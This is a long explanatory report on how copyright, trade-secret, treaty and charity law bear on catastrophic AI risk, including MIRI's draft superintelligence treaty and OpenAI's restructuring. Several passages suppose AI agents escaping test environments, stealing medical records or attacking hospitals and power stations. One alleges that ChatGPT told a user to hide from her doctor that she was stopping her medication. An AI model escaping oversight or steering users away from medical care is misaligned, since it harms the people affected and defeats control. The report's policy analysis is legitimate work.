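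Developers can also do without many of the books. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on no books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Since then, models have become good enough to write much of the replacement text. This "synthetic data" would probably let a developer keep some of the benefit of books it could no longer copy, because the earlier model that wrote it had already learned from them. Kaplan's discussion of reinforcement learning also suggests that models learn much of their skill at science and coding after their initial training on text.

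Copyright also does not cover the most dangerous knowledge, because it protects an author's expression but not the facts or methods described. A journal could refuse to license its virology papers for training, and this might keep some hazardous text out of a model. But the same methods could still reach the model through a textbook or a summary in someone else's words.

A country's strict copyright rules may also not cover models trained elsewhere. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. In July 2026, however, the Delhi High Court rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no jurisdiction over a case about training on American servers, though it refused to restrict ChatGPT while the case continues (Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026)).

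Most copyright owners want to be paid. The *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for AI use in 2025 while it was suing OpenAI. A plaintiff who might be able to stop a model from being trained will usually settle for a high enough price, and has no duty to consider whether the model is safe.

### Could a court order the destruction of a model?

An order to destroy a model would affect a developer far more than a licence fee would. The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of the things used to make them, such as printing plates. In its original complaint, the *Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its work. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete models they built on misused data.

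One obstacle is that the model may not count as a copy. London's High Court held in *Getty* in November 2025 that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance judgments, but the German reasoning would make it much easier to seek an order against the model itself. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books and found the training fair anyway, so a Californian plaintiff would have to win on fair use before a court needed to decide whether the model was a copy.

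Judges also have a choice of remedy. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also follow in copyright disputes, the Supreme Court held that judges must not automatically order an infringer to stop. They must consider whether money would be enough and what the public interest requires. Because so many people use ChatGPT, OpenAI could easily argue that such an order would harm the public interest.

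Even if a judge ordered a frontier model destroyed, the developer would keep its chips, its staff and what they had learned. It could train a replacement on licensed text, probably within months. The order would also depend on which books the company had copied, so it might destroy a harmless model and leave a dangerous one running. Such an order seems unlikely to reduce catastrophic risk much, except perhaps in an emergency when a few months' delay mattered.

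### What the lawsuits bring to light

Litigation forces companies to hand over documents, which is how the public learned about Anthropic's pirate libraries. Anthropic also gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what it had trained each model on, then took it back. Alsup held the resulting gaps in the evidence against the company. A New York court made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says its expert found only 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in them, or about one per 830,000 conversations (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)).

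Few regulators have seen as much of a developer's data as the publishers' lawyers received. They may use it only for the case, and the parties filed their full briefs under seal. The lawyers are searching the conversations for copied sentences. Searching them for attempts to make a weapon would require different experts and a different court order.

One more copyright lawyer would change very little, because so many already work on these cases. In *Bartz* alone, the authors' two firms counted about 34,400 hours, including time they still expected to spend, which is roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person. They asked for $187.5 million in fees, which the judge refused as a windfall. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* reports dozens of similar suits.

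### The guardrail that Bowen Wan didn't have

The best evidence that copyright can influence how AI behaves comes from a lawsuit that Bowen Wan's parents filed over her death. They contend that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, protects copyrighted text more firmly than medical safety. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told her not to let her doctor know she planned to stop taking her epilepsy medication.

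Companies may protect authors more carefully than patients partly because authors have better remedies. A publisher can collect fixed damages without proving a loss, while the Wans have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. Anthropic's filters also helped it win the training half of *Bartz*, which gives developers a clear legal reason to install such filters.

But the contrast with copyright has other explanations. Software can check whether an answer matches a known text, and hardly anyone needs ChatGPT to recite a novel. Medical advice is harder to define, and OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask about health and wellness every week. Under the Model Spec, users also can't unlock detailed instructions for biological or chemical weapons, so the contrast doesn't extend to the worst dangers.

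Lawyers could still borrow copyright's main advantage for a safety statute. The statute could set a fixed payment for each required test a developer skipped and let private plaintiffs sue for it. Federal courts would be a problem, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress can't let people sue there over a violation that did them no concrete harm. Raw Story met this requirement because unauthorised copying has long counted as an injury, but exposure to a slightly higher risk of catastrophe probably doesn't count as one. State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, so a state legislature would be a better place to try such a statute.

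### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Copyright may not protect a model's weights, since no human wrote them. Developers rely mainly on trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who takes it by improper means, and in extreme cases a judge can order its seizure before the defendant knows about the suit. Stealing trade secrets is also a crime. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files on the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of China.

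This is relevant to catastrophic risk because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Trade secret law encourages prevention, since it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. But reasonable measures fall well short of what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service, and no court can recall weights once they are on the internet. Ding was convicted nearly two years after his arrest. Better security rules, such as those in the EU's code of practice, would probably prevent more thefts than better lawsuits would.

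The same law gives developers a reason to keep safety information from the public. A description of how a company tests for dangerous abilities may help its competitors, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, so outside researchers couldn't read the text most likely to show what the model was planning.

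Legislatures can require more disclosure, but only within limits. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes data it had promised to keep confidential. But it can make disclosure a condition of selling a product if the company knows the terms when it submits the data. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists for possible publication.

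A safety statute should therefore specify what a developer must submit, who will see it and what the agency may publish. Giving the most sensitive material to officials in confidence avoids most of the difficulty. Few lawyers seem to work on this question, although trade secrecy is likely to come up in almost every dispute about disclosure.

The 2016 act also protects anyone, including employees, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. Statutes like SB 53 extend the protection to more safety reports, though their drafters may not have intended this, because they require a company to follow its own safety framework and so make failing to follow it a violation of law.

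### The dispute over distillation

A rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic warned that models built this way may lack the original's safeguards. If so, distillation spreads dangerous abilities to developers who have done none of the safety work.

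Existing law is poorly suited to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. American courts require a human author for copyright, so Claude's answers mostly have no copyright to infringe. Developers who trained on other people's text are also in an awkward position when they object to others training on theirs. A distiller could quote Judge Alsup's comparison of model training to a reader learning to become a writer. Anthropic would prefer the ruling against ROSS, since a distilled model competes directly with the original, but that ruling applies only to copyrighted material.

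Trade secret law looks more promising. However, a company can hardly call an answer secret after giving it to a customer, and the 2016 act expressly allows reverse engineering. The best precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). An insurance software company let anyone look up individual quotes online, and a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could be improper even though each one was public. The use of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers would strengthen Anthropic's argument. Anthropic could also sue for breach of its terms of use, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

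Collecting damages would be harder than winning the case, because a Chinese company can ignore an American judgment. But trade secret law also applies to anyone who uses a secret with reason to know it was obtained improperly, so a developer might be able to stop American cloud companies from hosting the distilled model. That would at least reduce its use in the United States. Blocking suspicious accounts quickly would probably protect a developer more than any of these claims.

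Making the law too strict could also hinder safety research. Researchers send models huge numbers of prompts to look for dangerous behaviour, and to the developer this can look much like distillation. If Congress creates a new offence, a lawyer could usefully draft an exemption for people who test models without training a competitor on the answers.

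## The Council of Europe convention and a proposed treaty on superintelligence

Only an international agreement could commit both the United States and China to restrain their developers. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is not yet in force and would do little about catastrophic risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted a much stricter agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. No government has adopted the draft.

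### How a treaty comes to bind a company

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI wrote the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part as observers, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China, along with 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

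A powerful, reluctant state has a lot of influence in a negotiation because it can walk out. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* reports that the United States wanted to exempt private companies, and that there were fears the talks would collapse over this. The convention's final text lets each state decide how to deal with companies.

The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. A state that signs a treaty becomes a party only when it ratifies it. Until then, it only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The United States, for example, signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996 and still hasn't ratified it.

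A government usually needs its legislature's approval to ratify a treaty. The European Parliament backed the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026. An American president normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but Congress has approved some agreements by simple majorities in both houses instead, including a 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles.

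A party to a treaty then has to make its own companies comply, which often takes a new statute. Federal prosecutors used the statute Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed her conviction because it read the statute as not covering an ordinary local crime. An AI treaty would likewise restrain OpenAI only as far as the American statute implementing it did.

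By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and their ratifications, added to the EU's, would bring the convention into force without binding the United States, Britain or China.

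Portfolio reports that, according to the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, progress is slow because governments improve their reputation by signing and can put off changing their laws. Ratifying would also start regular meetings of the parties, which could gradually develop stricter expectations than a government had in mind when it signed.

### What the convention requires

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, protect elections and courts from it, and guard against discrimination and misuse of personal data. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision.

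Article 16 is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It requires governments to adopt measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Governments must also consider whether to suspend or ban certain uses. A government could cite Article 16 when it makes developers test their models for knowledge of pathogens, since an engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, but the article doesn't oblige any government to require such tests. Under the explanatory report, a party can rely on its existing laws and even count non-binding guidance as a measure, so a government could ratify the convention and change almost nothing.

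The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks but can choose how, and must declare its choice. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, so its ratification gives frontier developers no new duties.

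The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions and the loose treatment of companies to limit the convention's effect. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An agent that escaped from a test and stole people's medical records would probably meet that condition, but by then the harm would have happened.

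Article 25 of the convention directs parties to exchange information about AI's serious effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. The convention's exclusion for research doesn't limit this provision. A foreign ministry lawyer could use Article 25 as the basis for an arrangement to share incident reports.

States can also add agreements to the convention. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which did. A protocol on frontier AI could work the same way. However, a treaty about democracy and human rights is an awkward starting point for an agreement with China, and outside states can join only if the existing participants all agree. Helping Norway ratify would bring the convention closer to taking effect, but it would hardly change what any frontier developer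 does.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, which could admit other members later. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The agreement's restrictions would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

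The main rules depend on the number of operations in a training run. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside the monitoring system:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
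| Above 10^24 | Banned, with a few possible exceptions | More than two years |

The ban would start at a hundredth of SB 53's threshold and a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have stopped the Chinese developer DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

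**Chip registration.** Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Private owners could keep their chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

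Inspectors would monitor the chips' use with the help of cameras and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. They could rerun some of the declared computations to check that the owner had described them honestly. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

Large sites are easy to find because they use so much power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find these smaller clusters. That seems workable if a private company is hiding chips from its own government, but it is much less reassuring if the government is helping to hide them.

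Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 facilities. But a data centre can use the same chips for a banned training process or a permitted chatbot, so inspectors would need much closer access than at a missile factory. Owners would worry about losing trade secrets and military information to a rival.

### Do falling compute needs defeat the limits?

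Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would become much easier to train:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100 chips | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | Banned |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22 years | Banned |
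| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | Banned |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 100 days | Allowed with approval |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 11 days | Allowed with approval |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10^21 | 4 days | No approval needed |

With fixed thresholds, a model as strong as today's largest could therefore fall outside the ban in a little over four years and outside all oversight in about eight and a half. A single technical advance could make this happen sooner. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of seven.

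The technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. To keep pace with a threefold improvement each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

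They therefore want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Verification would rely on interviews, auditors inside risky organisations and checks on where researchers work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. Governments could track a group that small. But a researcher can work out a better training method on a laptop, and stopping her from publishing it would raise a serious First Amendment problem in the United States. A treaty can't solve that problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

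AI systems could also do the banned research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable of advancing the field much. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading developers, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, which is harder than detecting the training of new ones.

In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) also doubt that rules based on computing power will work for long. They suggest studying licences for activities that anyone can do almost anywhere, such as driving and hunting. Most people obey those rules even though the police can't watch everyone. The comparison is useful for ordinary AI risks but less so for superintelligence, because society can survive a few unlicensed drivers, while MIRI's researchers think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

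The thresholds would still be useful as compute needs fall, since even a few years' delay would help if safety researchers used the time well. But because of that fall, a treaty adopted in 2035 would have to be far more intrusive than one adopted in 2027.

### How could the parties respond to a violation?

The draft's enforcement starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could use other means to disrupt the project. They would at least know which buildings to target, because most chips would be in known locations.

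Cutting off a country's chips and money is mostly lawful, but bombing its data centres usually isn't. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. Training a dangerous model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a treaty between the United States and China could not remove the Charter's protection from a country that never signed the treaty. The two countries could ask the Security Council to authorise force, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the request.

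Responding to a violation by one of the two leading powers would be even harder. Neither could safely attack the other, and economic sanctions would hurt both. The main deterrent would be that each could leave the agreement and resume training. This works only if each side believes it would detect a violation early enough to catch up, so enforcement against a great power depends almost entirely on verification.

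### What international law already requires

States already have some duties to prevent harm to each other, although no treaty applies them specifically to frontier AI. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a private smelter in Canada that had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible and required controls on the smelter. *Corfu Channel* (1949) concerned two British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

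A state isn't automatically responsible for everything its companies do, but these cases support a duty of due diligence. Under that duty, a state must take reasonable steps to stop serious harm from its territory that it knows about or should foresee. If American officials knew that a developer's agents were attacking hospitals abroad and did nothing, the victims' governments would have a good claim. They would have a much weaker claim that the United States should have stopped the developer from training the model. Governments also disagree about how far, if at all, the duty applies to computer networks.

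The law on weapons is more specific. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to have effective laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A lawyer could argue that a state breaches these duties if it lets a company release a model that gives expert help with pathogens. This argument is untested, but it doesn't need a new treaty.

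International law is often hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China has given it general consent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A government might still change its policy if its own lawyers advise that it is breaking the law, so a careful legal opinion could have some effect without a court.

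### How long would an agreement take?

American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958. The talks stalled over inspections, because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. After nearly five years of deadlock, negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, 1963. They left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and finished the text in ten days. Ministers signed it on August 5, the US Senate approved it in September, and it took effect on October 10, less than three months after the Moscow talks began.

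A similar scare might produce an AI agreement quickly, but the test ban was quick partly because the negotiators gave up on inspections, and MIRI's plan depends on them. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, allowed each side to inspect sites on the other's territory. It took nine years of intermittent talks and three more years to enter into force. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year for twelve years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about three hours on 16 H100s.

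The test ban was also useful without every country's consent. It reduced radioactive fallout even though France and China refused to join and China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would fail if one capable country stayed out and built it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years.

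These estimates are also the best argument for international law, because American regulation could stop every developer in California and still leave the world exposed to a foreign one. The argument is much weaker for risks that come from a particular company's carelessness, since a California rule that prevents a leak from a California laboratory reduces risk regardless of what China does.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

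*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

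If an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the US military had attacked. A quick, credible warning through the channel could help prevent retaliation. But public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. A government may also hesitate to admit an incident that reveals what its models can do.

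When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China opposed them. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nothing they have announced would limit either country's training runs, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

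Experts outside government have more room to discuss limits. In unofficial "Track Two" meetings, academics and former officials from the United States and China can test ideas without committing anyone. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in such meetings, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of quiet discussion had made the agreement possible. The agreement is a good sign that limits on AI can be negotiated, although the two leaders promised only what both probably wanted anyway, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

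Lawyers could help the new channel work in modest ways without waiting for a treaty. They could draft a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting it and a promise to keep the information confidential. American lawyers would also have to make sure that explaining a safety test to Chinese officials didn't breach export controls.

### AI systems that follow treaties

A different proposal, discussed in LawAI's December 2025 article *Treaty-Following AI*, is to build treaty compliance into AI itself. A treaty-following system would obey its government's instructions except when doing so would breach a specified treaty. For example, if the treaty banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, an AI agent managing a data centre would refuse to start one, even if a general ordered it to. If governments used such agents for much of their work, officials would find it harder to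 cheat, and rival governments would have less reason to expect cheating.

The other side would still have to confirm which system was running. A government could show inspectors an agent that follows the treaty and use an unrestricted copy elsewhere, so this approach would supplement chip inspections but not replace them. It also assumes developers can make an agent refuse reliably, but they can't yet guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment.

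Interpretation would be another source of conflict. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context, but governments applying this rule often disagree. An American and a Chinese AI agent might each follow its own government's reading of "training run". Lawyers from both countries could write several hundred test cases with agreed answers, such as whether ten smaller runs that share their results count as one. Writing them would expose disagreements before anyone signed, which would be useful even if no AI system ever took the test.

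### Drafting before a crisis

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their agreement today. They want to have a text ready in case that changes, and a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

Much of the legal drafting is still missing. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring chip factories to later annexes. Taiwan also needs its own arrangement, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips there and China would not accept Taiwan as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying one from nuclear law, under which Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the United States, lawyers would have to work out when moving private chips into monitored facilities counts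 as a taking of property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

Few lawyers seem to work on these questions. LawAI has a research programme on international regulatory institutions, but most of its recent publications concern domestic law and liability. A lawyer entering the field would have little competition but would probably see no result for years. If a scare led the United States and China to negotiate with only ten days to finish, about as long as the 1963 Moscow talks took, the negotiators would probably start from whatever text already existed.

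## OpenAI's restructuring: company and charity law

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI promise that a committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to stop the release of any model. They relied on charity law, not an AI statute, to enforce a purpose that OpenAI's founders had chosen. Most of what they obtained works through company law, the rules on who runs a company and whose interests its directors must serve. Charity law and company law both fall outside the four usual areas, though the promise resembles regulation because public officials obtained it.

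### Why two states could object

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, but in 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control.

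An ordinary company could have reorganised without consulting Delaware or California. But a charity's assets are tied to its purpose, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous to protect their own interests, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as well as Californian ones.

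Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions", but by then it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings credits pressure from her office and Bonta's for the change, and OpenAI mentioned its talks with them when it announced the decision. This is unusually direct evidence that legal work can change how a frontier developer is run.

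### What is a public benefit corporation?

The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, a stake then worth $130 billion (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to society. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

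That duty is weak, because courts will accept almost any balance that informed directors with no personal stake could sensibly choose. Also, only stockholders can sue over it, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation in Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano* (2026), 2 percent of OpenAI is about $17 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so a stock market listing would let many more investors sue, though few would do so to make the company earn less.

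### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general therefore asked for more than the standard duty. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones.

**Control.** The foundation holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

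When making decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against stockholders' profits as they usually would.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. SB 53 only requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the committee could stop a model that the statute would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director.

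**Notice and monitoring.** Bonta is entitled to 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and foundation directors twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

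The memorandum binds only OpenAI and California's attorney general, who can take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. It sets no fines. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, would have to rely on her general powers over Delaware charities. A member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken its promises could complain to either attorney general but couldn't sue to enforce the terms.

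Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, checked OpenAI's compliance term by term in September. The table combines its findings with later events:

| Term | Who can enforce it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes company directors | The foundation and the attorneys general | Two new directors in July 2026, no known removals |
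| Committee can halt a release | The foundation, under a contract with the company, and the attorneys general | Two formal requests to delay models |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The foundation, as a stockholder, and the attorneys general | No known case |
| Notice of major changes | The attorneys general | No known occasion |
| Meetings and yearly report | The attorneys general | Nothing public about the meetings; first report due in autumn 2026 |
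| A second director who sits only on the foundation's board | The attorneys general | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 |

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or whether the delays came after the restructuring. More recently, according to Parkiet, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. It is unclear whether the committee was behind that decision. If it was, the decision would be the best evidence so far that these terms matter.

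The monitoring terms seem to have worked less well. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the promised meetings didn't give him what he needed either. He could have brought the suit's nuisance and unfair competition claims even against a developer that had never been a charity.

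### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court. His main claim was that they had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, for-profit business. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

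OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. California once left enforcement to the attorney general alone, but in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964) the state's supreme court let a charity's trustees sue as well. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as the donor who had created the alleged trust, even though he had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money before OpenAI received it.

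Musk still had to show that a trust existed. A gift can create one if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. His evidence included a 2017 note in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, doubted the claim, telling Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract has no more control over a charity than a parent has over a grown child's career.

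The trial didn't settle the question. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide, on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). He had three years to sue from when he should have discovered the alleged breach, and Altman had sent him plans for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and 2019. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. He had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status (the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

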